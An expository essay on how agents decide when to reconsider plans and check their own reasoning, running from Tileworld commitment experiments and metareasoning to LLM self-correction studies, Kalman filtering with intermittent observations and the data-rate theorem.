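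The Tileworld is deliberately unrealistic so that an experimenter can change an agent's policy for reconsidering its plan and keep everything else the same. In a real building, an agent might do badly because of its camera, its wheels or that policy, and the experimenter would have to work out which.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, simplified the game further by removing the tiles, so that the agent scored by reaching a hole. The agent always knew the state of the whole grid. They compared a bold agent, which completed each plan before making another, with a cautious agent, which reconsidered after every step. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved. They set the rate of change by running the world's clock faster or slower than the agent's, and they fixed the time the agent took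 to make each plan.

In slowly changing worlds the bold agent did better, because the cautious agent spent much of its time confirming plans that were still good. In fast-changing worlds the cautious agent could do better if planning took little time, because the bold agent kept walking towards holes that had vanished. Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that replanned only after certain events, such as the target hole disappearing or a nearer one appearing, and these did better than an agent that ignored such events. Their rule works like a filter override, but it requires the agent to notice immediately when a hole vanishes on the far side of the grid.

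### Does the ranking always reverse?

In the original Tileworld, an agent's only aim was to fill holes, so it had little to think about. Pollack argues in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* that this made it hard to study the benefits of extra deliberation. In the enhanced version, tiles and holes have shapes, and the agent earns more points when the shapes match. The agent can carry several tiles at once, but this burns fuel faster, and it has to refuel at a gas station. It can also earn points by building stockpiles of tiles.

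Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination, or 7,854 trials in all. Each trial lasted long enough for the agent to move 80,000 squares. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before completing its plan, while the least committed one interrupted its actions whenever it perceived a change.

The most committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change. The difference was not statistically significant in the slowest world, where scores varied widely between trials. It was clearest at a rate of 20 on a scale from 1 to 60, and was no longer significant at 60, where both agents failed at nearly everything. Pollack explains why the difference grew and then shrank by two losses that increase with the rate of change. The agent loses time to thinking, which makes commitment more valuable, and it misses opportunities, which matters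 more when it can complete only a small share of its tasks.

In Pollack's experiments, commitment became less valuable in the fastest worlds but never became harmful, whereas in the simplified Tileworld it did. The agents differed slightly, though. Pollack's committed agent had an override for important options, which a bold agent lacks. Pollack's least committed agent reconsidered only when it perceived a change, while a cautious agent reconsiders even when nothing has happened. An advantage for the less committed agent would also be hard to detect when both agents score close to zero.

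### An agent that calculates when to reconsider

If the best policy depends on the rate of change, a designer who does not know that rate cannot choose the policy in advance. Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001) let the agent choose while it was running. It used a method by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberation as an action. Before each step, the agent estimates the value of deliberating and compares it with the value of the next action in its plan.

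Their Tileworld agent was not told when or where new holes appeared. It knew only how often they did so on average. From this it estimated n, the number of holes that had appeared since it last deliberated. It then reconsidered if

distance to the target hole > average distance to a square of the grid ÷ n

The right-hand side is meant to estimate the distance to the nearest new hole. On a 20-by-20 grid where the agent can also move diagonally, the average distance from a square near the centre is about 6.7 steps. An agent five steps from its target continues if it expects one new hole but reconsiders if it expects two, because the right-hand side then falls to about 3.3.

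The estimate is too optimistic when n is large. With two holes in random places, the nearer one is on average about 5.3 steps from the centre, but the formula gives 3.3. With four, the nearest is about 4.1 steps away, but the formula gives 1.7. The agent therefore reconsiders more often than the positions of the new holes justify.

Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold and a cautious one, using 25 trials for each setting. Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 time steps, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 steps. The rate of change was the ratio of the world's speed to the agent's, and it ranged from 1 to 80. Making a plan took the agent 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps.

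When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one at rates of change up to about 28, and the cautious agent did better at higher rates. Assuming the lifetimes of holes are measured in steps of the world's clock, a new hole appeared about once every five moves at that rate and lasted about 21 moves on average. The adaptive agent did better than both at every rate.

The bold agent's lead in slow worlds is surprising, because planning was free and the cautious agent lost no time by replanning. Schut and Wooldridge say only that the result fits the intuition that an agent should keep its plan when little is likely to change. One possible reason is that the cautious agent turns away from an old hole whenever a nearer one appears, and the old hole vanishes before the agent returns. The reversal is also not very secure, because a study by Schut and Wooldridge the year before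 found the bold agent ahead when planning was free, with a lead that shrank to almost nothing in very fast worlds.

When planning took time, the adaptive agent lost most of its advantage in effectiveness and scored very close to the bold agent. The cautious agent did worst when a plan took four steps, because it planned before every move and so spent four-fifths of its time planning.

Schut and Wooldridge still judged the adaptive agent better than the bold one because it reached a similar score with far fewer moves, which matters for a robot with a small battery. If the number of moves doesn't matter, however, the two agents were about equal, and the claim that the adaptive agent outperforms fixed policies is clearly true only when planning takes no time.

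The adaptive agent also reconsidered sooner when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is planning, so the plan needs revising earlier. But their rule may be partly responsible. Their general model subtracts the time that deliberation takes from its value, while the Tileworld version compares only distances. Longer planning therefore doesn't count directly against reconsidering, but it does make n grow faster, which gives the agent more reason to reconsider.

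### Agents that cannot see the whole grid

These experiments provide good evidence that no single degree of commitment is best everywhere, but much less evidence about how often a real robot should reconsider its plan. The test world was very small, a grid of 400 squares with about four holes, and planning in the simplified game means finding the nearest hole. The adaptive agent also received the correct rate at which holes appear, and that rate never changed during a run.

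A more serious limitation is that the agents could see the whole grid whenever they planned. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, call such an environment accessible, and note that agents working in real time cannot assume complete access to their environment. Their 2000 experiments had varied how much of the grid an agent could see, how fast the world changed and how reliable the agent's actions were, all of which affect performance in the Tileworld. In the 2001 experiments, they set the range of sight to 20 squares, enough to see the whole grid from anywhere.

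When an agent can see the whole world, reconsidering its plan also updates its estimate of the world's state. A cautious agent sees at once that its target has vanished and turns to another hole. An agent with limited sight may reconsider and find nothing new. Suppose an agent can see only three squares in each direction, and it heads for a hole ten moves away that it has just learned about from another agent. The hole comes into view after seven moves. If the world runs at a rate of 28 and holes last as long as in the 2001 experiments, there is a 33% chance that the hole will have vanished by then. A cautious agent that assumes its record is still correct will make the same plan before each of those seven moves, unless it happens to see another hole. If the hole has vanished, the agent plans seven times and still walks towards an empty square, as a bold agent would.

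An agent that keeps track of the age of its information can sometimes benefit from reconsidering without a new observation. The delivery robot that saw door 7 open should take the route through it only if it sets out within 7.4 minutes. If someone stops the robot in the corridor for ten minutes first, it should switch to the route without doors, although it has seen nothing new. Under a policy of reconsidering only after a visible change, the robot would keep its original plan, because only the age of its information has changed.

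## Self-monitoring and the regress of reasoning about reasoning

A robot stopped in a corridor for ten minutes may need a new route even though it has seen nothing new, so it needs some process to detect that its information has aged. This is a simple case of self-monitoring, in which a process checks the agent's own beliefs, plans or reasoning for faults and repairs those it can. Self-monitoring is a form of metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. Schut and Wooldridge illustrate the difference with chess, where choosing an opening move is ordinary reasoning and deciding whether the opening deserves any thought is metareasoning. In their account, metareasoning controls how an agent uses its thinking time and helps it recover from errors in its reasoning.

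If a monitor could also find outdated beliefs, an agent could maintain its world model with far fewer observations. Around 1980, several researchers designed programs that reasoned about themselves, and their designs show fairly clearly which faults such a program can find.

### Planning how to plan

A planner has to decide which part of a plan to work on next. Many programs of the 1970s kept a list of waiting tasks and gave each a priority. Stefik (1981) objected in *Planning and Meta-Planning* that the right priority for one task can depend on all the others. Ten tasks form 45 pairs that might interact, and twenty form 190, so the rules for setting priorities soon become unmanageable.

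Stefik's program MOLGEN, which planned gene-cloning experiments, divided this knowledge into layers. Each layer creates and schedules the steps of the layer below it:

| Layer | What it deals with | Example of a step |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | the order of strategy steps | a simple fixed loop |
| Strategy | the process of planning | guess, because no safe step is left |
| Design | the plan for the experiment | add a laboratory step that removes a difference from the goal |
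| Laboratory | bacteria, genes, enzymes | cut a DNA molecule with an enzyme |

Stefik called the work of the strategy layer meta-planning, and it has four operations. Focus finds new design work and carries it out. A design step that lacks information stops and waits, and Resume restarts it when the information arrives. In one experiment, MOLGEN worked out that a certain enzyme must not cut the rat insulin gene, but the plan did not yet contain a step that used the enzyme. MOLGEN held the requirement until it added the cutting step, then applied it. When Focus and Resume have nothing left to do, Guess gets a rating from each waiting step for its best guess and makes the highest-rated one. If the requirements conflict, Undo tries to withdraw a guess.

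Because of a programming error, MOLGEN for a time applied the priorities of its design steps in reverse order. It still seemed to make correct decisions, but it kept starting tasks and suspending them for lack of information, and it never completed a plan. This was a single accident in one program, and Stefik made no systematic measurements, but it suggests that knowing what order to work in can decide whether a planner finishes.

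MOLGEN also checked its own choices by simulating each laboratory step after choosing it and comparing the predicted result with the goal. This could reveal a mistake because the simulation sometimes used more complete knowledge than MOLGEN had used to choose the step. But both the predicted result and the goal came from inside the program. MOLGEN never ran a real experiment, and Stefik left execution monitoring to later research. He noted that the program would then have to decide what to observe and what to do when a step violated its expectations.

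### A program that describes itself

Jon Doyle, whose truth maintenance system recorded the reasons for beliefs, wanted a program to reason about everything it did. In *Reflexive Interpreters*, Doyle (1978) proposed problem solvers that could introspect to control which inferences they make. *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection* (Doyle, 1980) developed this into a design. The program describes its own beliefs, desires, intentions, past actions and skills in the same language it uses to describe the world, so it can reason about itself and the world in the same way.

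The program also stores each inference as a reason, which a later reason can defeat. In Doyle's example, a robot at a door sees a woman approaching and considers holding the door for her. Chivalry is a reason to do so, but the thought that she may find chivalry insulting defeats it. General politeness is another reason, which nothing defeats, so the robot holds the door. A program that keeps such records can later identify which inference caused a mistake.

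Doyle gives examples of faults that this kind of program could find by examining only itself. It might put off decision A until it has made B, B until it has made C, and C until it has made A. If it detected this circle, it could make one of the decisions arbitrarily, preferably one that would be easy to change later. It might also detect that two of its plans needlessly repeat the same action.

A program's record of its own actions can still have gaps. Suppose a routine for moving a block first clears another block off the top and does not record this. If the program knows how the routine works, it can infer that it may have moved the other block, and so has reason to doubt that block's stored position. It would have to look to find out where the block is now.

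Doyle did not complete a working version. He guessed that the records would take about 100 times as much space as those of a conventional program, and reported that earlier programs of this kind had spent a quarter of an hour of computing time on trivial problems. He accepted this overhead because he expected good records to keep searches from growing exponentially. If a search takes 2ⁿ steps without records and 100n steps with them, the records save work from n = 10 onwards. Doyle expected the steps to grow in proportion to n when records were kept, but he could not test this without a complete program.

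An agent using the "running arguments" in Agre's thesis decides afresh at every moment. It also relies on stored reasons but needs no separate monitor. Agre studied how agents and their surroundings interact, and then looked for the simplest machinery that could produce the behaviour. By that standard, a designer should add a monitor only if the agent cannot do as well without it.

### An endless tower of interpreters

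The most thorough form of self-access came from programming languages. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, and it can be written in the language it runs. Brian Cantwell Smith used this in 3-Lisp, a language he presented in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982). A 3-Lisp program can move up to the level of the interpreter running it. There it can inspect the current expression, the values of its variables and the remaining work, and change them before continuing.

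The interpreter is a 3-Lisp program too, so another interpreter runs it, and another runs that one. Wand and Friedman, in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, describe this as an infinite tower in which each interpreter runs the one below. A computer can implement the tower because only finitely many levels hold anything particular to the user's program at any moment. Above the highest level the program has reached, every interpreter predictably runs a standard copy of itself, so the implementation can leave those levels out and create one only when the program moves up to it.

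A 3-Lisp version of the delivery robot's planner could therefore inspect the variable that holds the state of door 7, find the line of the program that set it to "open", and trace every later calculation that used that value. None of this would reveal that a colleague has since closed the door.

### What each further level costs

3-Lisp shows that a program can in principle have endless levels, but an agent that reasons at every level must spend time on each one. Deciding how long to think about a route takes thought, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. Philosophers and economists have often taken this regress to rule out an agent that reasons optimally about its own reasoning.

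Whether it is fatal depends on how fast the cost falls from level to level. Suppose planning takes ten minutes, monitoring the planning takes one minute, monitoring the monitor takes six seconds, and each further level again takes a tenth of the time of the one below. All the monitoring together takes 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …, or about 1.11 minutes. This adds only 11% to the planning time even if the levels never end. In general, if each level costs a fraction r of the one below, the total overhead is r ÷ (1 − r):

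| Cost of a level relative to the one below | Overhead of all the levels above planning |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |
| 100% | no limit |

A monitor that repeats the planner's reasoning to check it belongs in the last row. Designers of working programs gave the higher levels little to do. Stefik recommends adding layers until the topmost interpreter needs only trivial knowledge, and MOLGEN reached that point with three layers. He also mentions TEIRESIAS, which used rules about rules to choose among the rules of MYCIN, a medical advice program. TEIRESIAS's designer considered a further level, of rules about those rules, but found no examples in medicine. Doyle let his program deliberate about how to proceed with a decision, but not about how to proceed with that deliberation.

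An agent that stops reasoning about its own reasoning at some level leaves that level unexamined. MOLGEN guesses only when it has run out of safe steps, which suits genetics experiments because few of the possible plans work. Stefik points out that if most plans would work, a program should guess early to save effort. He suggests adding another strategy layer to choose between the two policies. Its value would depend on how much MOLGEN's problems vary, and it too would follow a fixed rule.

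The economist Barton Lipman studied the regress as a whole in *How to Decide How to Decide How to…* (1991). In his model, an agent is unsure which option is best and can compute more before choosing, but is also unsure which computation to perform. Lipman gives conditions under which this sequence of problems reaches a point where considering a further level changes nothing. The idea of choosing optimally under such limits is therefore coherent, but his result does not give a real agent a way to reach that point with the computation it has.

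### Whether a thought is worth its time

An agent with only one monitoring level still needs a rule for using it. Russell and Wefald supplied one in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), the method behind Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive Tileworld agent. In their method, a computation is useful only if it could change what the agent does next. Let α be the action that now looks best and c a computation that the agent could carry out first. The value of the computation is approximately

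V(c) = E[maxₐ U_c(a) − U_c(α)] − T(c)

U_c(a) is the agent's estimate, after computation c, of how good action a is. E is the average over the possible results of the computation, and T(c) is the loss caused by the time the computation takes. The formula resembles the one for the value of information, but the agent consults its own stored knowledge instead of observing the world.

For example, the delivery robot estimates that route A takes 8 minutes and route B takes 9. Half a minute of calculation would show whether B takes 6 minutes or 12, which are equally likely. If B takes 6, the robot switches and saves 2 minutes, and if it takes 12, the robot stays with A and saves nothing. The average saving is 1 minute, so the robot gains half a minute on average after subtracting the time spent calculating. If the only possible results were 8.5 and 9.5 minutes, the robot would choose A either way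 and should skip the calculation.

To make this practical, Russell and Wefald consider one step of computation at a time and assume that the agent will act immediately afterwards. Like a greedy choice of observations, this rule can miss two calculations that are worth making together although neither has value alone.

Estimating V(c) also takes time. Suppose the monitor needs 0.1 minutes to assess each possible computation, and only one in ten is worth running, with a saving of half a minute after subtracting the time it takes to run. The monitor then spends a minute on assessments for every half-minute it saves, so the agent would do better without it.

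Lin, Kolobov and colleagues examined how hard the exact calculation is in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015). One of their examples is a drone that must use energy to stay in place while it plans, or else drift. They prove that deciding optimally between further planning and action is at most polynomially harder than the same planning problem with planning time treated as free. Metareasoning therefore does not introduce a new class of difficulty, but this result is less useful for a drone that has to limit its planning because it lacks the resources to solve the original problem. Lin and colleagues also conclude that optimal metareasoning is impractical in general and turn to approximations.

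A monitor can be worth the time it takes if the designer does most of the calculation beforehand. Hansen and Zilberstein showed how in *Monitoring and Control of Anytime Algorithms* (2001). An anytime algorithm has an answer ready whenever the agent interrupts it, and the answer usually improves with time. A designer can estimate how fast it improves from earlier runs. Hansen and Zilberstein use these estimates to compute a policy that tells the agent how long to run the algorithm and when to stop and inspect its progress. Their calculation includes the time each inspection takes and covers more than one step ahead.

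Suppose a robot's route planner has found either a 10-minute or a 16-minute route after one minute, with equal probability, and always has the 10-minute route after two. Planning and travel together take an average of 14 minutes if the planner always stops after one minute, and 12 if it always runs for two. If the robot inspects the route after one minute and continues planning only if it is the 16-minute one, the average falls to 11.5 minutes plus the inspection time. Monitoring therefore saves time here if an inspection takes less than half a minute. At run time, the robot only has to look up what to do.

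Russell and Subramanian took this shift from the agent to its designer further in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They call a program bounded optimal if no other program for the same machine does better on average in the environment it is meant for. The agent need not decide optimally or reason optimally about its own reasoning. If a program with no monitor does best, it is bounded optimal. The regress ends because the designer compares whole programs by their results, although finding the best program may be very hard.

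They also use a weaker standard, under which a program may need a machine faster by some fixed factor. For example, if a program needs to know its deadline in advance but the deadline is unknown, the agent can run it with a limit of 1 second, then 2, then 4, and so on, keeping the last completed answer. When the interruption comes, the last completed run took more than a quarter of the total time. On a machine four times as fast, the agent would therefore always have an answer at least as good as the original machine would have produced knowing the deadline, without spending any time on monitoring.

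Russell and Subramanian define bounded optimality relative to a given kind of environment, so a designer who wrongly expects doors to move once a day may choose a program that is optimal for a different kind of building from the one the agent will work in.

### What a monitor can learn from the record

All these replies concern the resources that monitoring uses. An unseen change in the world raises a different problem, which would remain even if monitoring used no resources. A monitor that examines only the agent's record can get no more information about the world than the record contains.

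Information theory makes this precise. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let W be the present state of the world, R everything stored in the agent, including its clock and its dynamics model, and M whatever the monitor concludes. The information that R and M together have about W can be divided up in two ways:

I(W; R) + I(W; M | R) = I(W; M) + I(W; R | M)

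The bar means "given that one already knows". The monitor works only from R, so to someone who knows R, its conclusion adds nothing about W, and the second term is zero. The last term cannot be negative. It follows that

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; R)

This is the data-processing inequality. It holds for any monitor, however clever, and for any number of monitors that watch one another.

In the building with 20 doors, a door that is equally likely to be open or closed before the robot looks has a state worth one bit. The robot's last observation of the door loses value as follows:

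| Minutes since the observation | Bits it still provides about the door now |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 19 | 0.06 |
| 60 | 0.0002 |

After 19 minutes, an agent can recover at most 0.06 bits about that door by examining its own entry for it, while it would get one bit from one correct look.

A monitor can still be useful despite the inequality, which limits what can be inferred from the record, because an agent with limited time has not drawn all those inferences. MOLGEN's simulation found mistakes because the program had not used all its knowledge when it first chose, and Doyle's program could find a circle among its decisions because its records contained the whole circle. A monitor can also use an entry's age to calculate how far to trust it. For the robot with the old observation of door 7, that calculation is enough to justify changing its route.

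Doyle renamed his truth maintenance system the "Reason Maintenance System" partly because it "has nothing to do with truth". He also left out how the program would get its sensors, and noted that a program whose routines take in all new information automatically would be unconscious of its environment. To be conscious of it in Doyle's sense, the program would need to know about its sensors and use them deliberately.

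Once such a program does look, its stored reasons become useful. In one of Doyle's examples, a program lifts a crane that should raise a heavy object, but its sensors report that the object has not moved. The program might have only imagined lifting the crane, its sensors might be wrong, or the cable might have snapped. As in truth maintenance, it can use its stored reasons to trace the conflict back to its beliefs about the lift, the sensors and the cable, and then deliberate about which to give up.

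When a plan conflicts with a belief, a badly chosen rule for deciding which to give up can protect an outdated belief. Doyle suggests that if a program plans to move a block and finds another block in the way, it should give up the move and not the belief about the other block. That is sensible if the other block is still there. If someone has taken it away, the program will plan around an empty space, and the new plan will be consistent with the record each time the program checks it.

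A monitor can do little about missing information. Schut and Wooldridge describe a case in which a laboratory needed 48 hours to identify an infection, and MYCIN could not reach a decision before then. TEIRESIAS could explain why MYCIN was waiting, but the physician had to decide whether to act on early signs of bacterial growth.

A monitor that finds an entry too old can likewise request a new observation. It then has to decide which entry to check first and whether the check is worth the time, so it again faces the problem of choosing observations. A monitor with its own sensor avoids the inequality because it no longer works only from the record, but someone still has to decide where to point the sensor.

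### Self-checking in language models

Language models made self-monitoring easy to test, because a researcher can ask a model to review its own answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues did so in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They had models answer questions, then go through two rounds of looking for problems in their answers and answering again. In a second condition, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

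| Model and questions | First answer | After two rounds of self-correction | With the answer key deciding when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Every score in the table fell without outside help. The last column shows that retrying can help when something reliable indicates that an answer is wrong, but guessing alone would produce part of that gain. The common-sense questions have five options, so a program that guessed twice among the remaining four after each wrong answer would raise a score of 75.8% to 87.9%, close to GPT-3.5's 89.7%.

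These models are now several generations old, and training has since changed the result. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) rewarded Gemini 1.5 Flash for improving on its first attempt and tested it on competition mathematics. Before the training, a second attempt lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%, but afterwards it raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%.

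The change came mostly from the model spoiling fewer correct answers. Training cut the share of correct answers it spoiled from about 30% to about 2%, and raised the share of wrong answers it repaired from about 10% to about 15%. A checker therefore needs a very low rate of false alarms when most first answers are right. If 95.5% of them are right, as with GPT-4 on school mathematics, a checker that spoils one correct answer in twenty loses more than it could gain by repairing every error.

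Models may also fail to correct errors in their own work that they can correct in other people's. For *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui inserted the same errors either into a user's message or into the model's own partial answer. On average, the 14 models tested failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own text that they could correct in the user's. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference. The models evidently could find the errors but did not start looking for them, which Tsui attributes to training text that seldom shows people correcting themselves.

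The best results for self-checking come from mathematics. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had a model write a proof, check it for gaps in a separate step, and revise it, accepting only proofs that passed repeated checks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the procedure solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Choosing the best of 32 ordinary attempts by the same model earned 31.6% of the points. The difference is large, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking, because the procedure also gives the model more chances to rewrite its proofs.

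Shao and colleagues built checking into the training of *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). They first trained a model to find faults in proofs, then used it to reward another model for good proofs and honest assessments of its own work. Without this training, a model that wrote and assessed a proof in the same response tended to judge it correct even when the separate checker easily found errors. Using a large amount of computation to generate and check proofs, the trained system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students.

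A model's reports about its own internal processing are less reliable. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted a concept, such as a loud voice, into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed an inserted thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials with the most favourable settings, and almost never claimed to notice one when Lindsey had inserted nothing. Its reports therefore depended partly on its internal state, but it missed most of the changes.

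The successes in mathematics are consistent with the data-processing inequality. The statement of an Olympiad problem contains everything that determines whether a proof is right, so more computation alone can uncover an error. A model that looked up the number of free seats on a flight an hour ago can reread its notes, find a mistake in its arithmetic, and recognise that seats on a popular route may sell out within an hour. But it has to query the airline again to find out whether someone has bought the last one.

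## What it costs to keep an estimate fresh

Each new observation uses time, energy or money, so an agent that tracks something changeable has to decide how often to look. How often it needs to look depends on how quickly the error in its estimate grows between observations and whether that error can grow without limit.

### The square-root rule

Suppose a robot tracks a trolley that people keep nudging along a corridor. The trolley is equally likely to move either way, so the robot's best guess is always where it last saw the trolley. The variance of that guess, meaning its expected squared error, grows by s every minute. Each look carries a penalty c and resets the variance to zero. We choose units so that a squared error of 1 adds a penalty of 1 per minute.

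If the robot looks every T minutes, looking costs c/T per minute. The variance rises steadily from 0 to sT between looks, so it averages sT/2. The total cost per minute is

c/T + sT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + s/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2c/s), with a cost of √(2cs) per minute

For c = 2 and s = 1, the robot should look every 2 minutes, at a total cost of 2 per minute:

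| Minutes between looks | Cost of looking | Cost of error | Total per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.25 |

An interval half or twice as long as the best one raises the total cost by only 25%. A designer can therefore misjudge the rate of drift by a factor of four and still do fairly well. But a sensor that costs a quarter as much to use only halves the total cost.

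*Optimal Update Times for Stale Information Metrics Including the Age of Information* (Ferguson and Kleinrock, 2023) gives a more general rule. Let f(t) be the value per minute of having information that is t minutes old. The agent should update as soon as f(t) falls to the average gain per minute since the last update, after subtracting that update's cost, c. Waiting raises this average until that point and lowers it afterwards. If the value falls in a straight line, f(t) = a − bt, the best interval is √(2c/b), which is the square-root rule again.

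They point out that an agent can apply this rule without knowing f in advance, as long as it can measure the current value as it goes. This works for one of their examples, a factory whose output falls until the owner retools it, because the owner can see the output fall. A robot usually gets no signal that its record is outdated.

The result is different when the error has an upper limit. Another of their examples is a stored copy of a file, which is worth 1 per hour while it matches the original and nothing afterwards. If the original changes at random ρ times an hour, the copy's expected value per hour after t hours is e^(−ρt). Its total expected value cannot exceed 1/ρ, so an update that costs more than that is never worth making. With one change an hour and a cost of 0.2, the best interval between updates is about 50 minutes, but with more than five changes an hour the agent should stop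 updating the copy. This never happens with the trolley, because its squared error keeps growing until a look is worth making, even at a high cost.

### Noisy and delayed looks

If each reading of the trolley's position has an error with variance r, and the robot starts afresh from every reading, the noise adds r to the cost at all times. The best interval stays the same. But the robot can do better by combining each reading with its previous estimate. A reading with variance r and an estimate with variance P combine into an estimate with variance Pr/(P + r). Once the robot has been doing this for a while, the total cost per minute is

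c/T + ½√(s²T² + 4rsT)

With c = 2 and s = 1 as before, the best intervals are:

| Variance of the sensor's error | Best interval in minutes | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.9 |

Because the robot averages its readings here, a worse sensor is a reason to look more often, but a noisy look can be worthless when choosing between two routes.

If each reading is already d minutes old when it arrives, the variance starts at sd instead of zero. This adds sd to the cost per minute but doesn't change the best interval. With a delay of 3 minutes, the robot should still get a reading every 2 minutes, at a total cost of 5. It then has to request each reading before the previous one has arrived, which Ferguson and Kleinrock note can be the best policy.

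For the file that changes once an hour, a delay does change the best interval between updates. If each copy is an hour old on arrival, the interval rises from 50 minutes to about 109, and if the delay exceeds 1.6 hours, no update is worth making. Ferguson and Kleinrock also consider an agent that loses its connection at random. The more often this happens, and the longer it lasts, the more often the agent should update while it is connected.

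### When errors multiply

The trolley's variance grows at a constant rate, but in an unstable system an error grows at a rate proportional to its size. A balancing robot that leans slightly will soon lean further, and a mistake about its angle grows in the same way. If observations of such a system arrive less often than some threshold rate, they cannot keep the average error under control.

In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) found this threshold for sensors that report over an unreliable wireless network. The Kalman filter is the standard method for updating an estimate of a linear system from noisy readings. At each step, the system multiplies its state by a and adds a random disturbance with variance q. An observation arrives with probability λ, and when it doesn't, the filter relies on prediction alone.

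The threshold is easiest to derive with a perfect sensor. Let P be the variance of the error just before an observation is due. If the observation arrives, the next variance is only q, from the new disturbance. If it is lost, the next variance is a²P + q, because multiplying an error by a multiplies its square by a². On average, therefore,

next P = (1 − λ)a²P + q

This settles at a finite value only if (1 − λ)a² is less than 1, which means that

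λ > 1 − 1/a²

The threshold is 0.31 for a = 1.2 and 0.75 for a = 2. Sinopoli and colleagues show that it is the same with a noisy sensor. For a = 1.2 and q = 1, a perfect sensor gives these averages:

| Probability that an observation arrives | Long-run average variance |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 3.6 |
| 0.35 | 16 |
| 0.31 | 156 |
| 0.30 | grows without limit |

Long gaps between observations cause this. A gap that is one observation longer is 1 − λ times as likely, but its squared error is about a² times as large. When the arrival probability λ is below the threshold, the squared error grows faster with gap length than the probability of the gap falls. In a simulation by Sinopoli and colleagues with a = −1.25, where the threshold is 0.36, the error grew much more at λ = 0.3 than at λ = 0.4.

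"Without limit" describes the average squared error, not every run. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out that the variance settles into a stable distribution on either side of the threshold, and that the threshold depends on how error is measured. By the same reasoning, averaging the size of the error instead of its square gives a threshold of 1 − 1/a, or only 0.5 for a = 2. For systems with several interacting quantities, Sinopoli and colleagues could generally give only bounds on the threshold. Mo and Sinopoli later calculated it under fairly mild conditions in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010).

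The threshold also holds only if observations arrive at random. Suppose a = 2 and q = 1, and the robot gets a perfect reading at exactly every fourth step. The variance goes through 1, 5, 21 and 85 and then repeats, so its average is 28. This is large but finite, whereas three times as many observations would be too few to keep the average finite if they arrived at random. An agent that controls its own camera can therefore manage with far fewer observations, if it spaces them regularly, than an agent that depends on an unreliable link.

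### How much each observation has to contain

An observation can arrive on time and still contain too little information. The data-rate theorem states that a controller can stabilise a system that multiplies its state by *a* at each step only if it receives more than log₂ *a* bits per step. The threshold is 0.26 bits for *a* = 1.2 and 1 bit for *a* = 2.

Suppose the controller knows only that the state lies somewhere in an interval of length L. One step later, the interval has length aL. An R-bit message can identify which of 2^R equal parts contains the state, leaving an interval of length aL/2^R. This is shorter than L only if 2^R is greater than a. For a = 1.2, one bit every three steps is enough, because the interval grows by a factor of 1.73 in that time and the bit halves it. One bit every four steps is too little, because the interval then grows by a factor of 2.07.

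*Control Capacity* (2017) describes the same limit in terms of binary digits. If a = 2, each step shifts every digit of the state up one place. A digit that was too small to matter becomes significant, and the controller must learn it to cancel it. If the controller learns fewer digits than move up, the unknown part of the state keeps growing.

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) showed in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that the number of different messages a controller needs, if it receives one at every step, is the whole-number part of *a* plus one. For any *a* below 2, two messages are enough, and they can mean "left" and "right".

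Suppose a = 1.2, the state lies within 10 of the target, and no disturbance exceeds 1. The controller learns only which side of the target the state is on, and pushes the other way by 1.2 × 10 ÷ 2 = 6. Whatever the exact state was, it is now within 0.6 × 10 + 1 = 7 of the target. Repeating this gives limits of 5.2, 4.1 and 3.5, which continue to fall toward 2.5.

This scheme fails if a single disturbance is larger than assumed. The state is then outside the interval, the controller's pushes are too weak, and the controller can't detect this from the messages "left" and "right". Kostina and colleagues therefore reserve an occasional message for reporting whether the state is still within the assumed limits. If it isn't, the controller searches larger and larger intervals until it finds the state again. Each check uses an observation that could have made the estimate more precise, but without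 these checks the controller could go on refining an estimate of the wrong region.

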